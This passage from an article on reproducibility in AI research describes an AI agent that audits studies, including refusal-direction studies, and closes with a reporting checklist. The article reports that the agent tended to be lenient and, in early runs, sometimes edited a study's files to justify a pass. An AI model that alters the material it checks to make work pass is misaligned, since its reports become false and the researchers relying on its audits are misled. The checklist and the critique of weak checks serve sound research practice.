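Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their plans, results and conclusions were consistent. These figures overstate how often the findings were wrong, because the agent evaluated each study three times and a study failed a check if it failed in any of the three evaluations. The reproducibility checks also covered redundant code, on which the agent and human reviewers agreed only 30% to 40% of the time.

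The lack of uncertainty estimates is a clearer problem. None of the 20 AI-generated studies passed the check for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, while 60% of the human repositories did.

The agent agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checks overall, but on about 45% when it could not run the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had identified, plus 51 they had missed. However, the reviewers had helped write the paper, and only one of them examined each study. The agent also tended to be lenient, and in early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass.

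Its test of generalisation was also weak. A finding passed if it worked for at least one example on a new model, and the agent could try up to three models or datasets. A refusal direction that changed a single answer in one new model might pass, so this check cannot replace the causal tests and controls. Running a refusal study's code is still worthwhile, especially to check that the random directions went through the same steps as the refusal direction.

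### A reporting checklist

Many papers do not name their backend, so other researchers cannot tell whether they have repeated the same experiment. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing a container or a file listing exact software versions. For models that run on a company's servers, they also recommend recording the date and repeating important tests, because the provider may change the model or software without notice.

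Results for individual prompts are just as important, and each prompt needs the same identifier in every condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has results for 5,000 items per condition but does not link the items across conditions. This made a paired test impossible, so the paper compares the averages of three runs instead.

The original answers should be available too, because scoring rules can change the result. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's maths accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

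Leaving out failed attempts makes a finding look more general than it is. If a researcher tests eight models, finds the effect in five and reports only those five, readers will calculate a lower bound of 55% on the share of models that show the effect. With all eight included, the lower bound is 29%. Models that could not be tested do not count as failures, but readers still need to know about them.

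| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Exact model files, with checksums and any conversion or quantisation |
| Engine and version | Inference backend, version and all non-default settings, including caching and attention kernels |
| Precision | Number format of the weights, activations and stored attention values |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, and batch size |
| Token IDs | The exact tokens the model received for each prompt |
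| Template | Chat template, system prompt and any special tokens added by the backend |
| Decoding | Sampling settings, penalties, random seeds and maximum answer length |
| Hook point | Component, token position, layer numbering, and whether the hook is before or after normalisation |
| Layer selection | All candidate layers and positions, the selection rule and the prompts used to choose |
| Controls | Type, number and strength of control directions, with their results |
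| Criteria | Minimum effect, equivalence margin and planned tests, with the date they were fixed |
| Per-prompt results | Original answers and every judge's label, linked across models, backends and interventions |
| Failed attempts | Excluded models, unsuccessful hook points and abandoned runs, with reasons |
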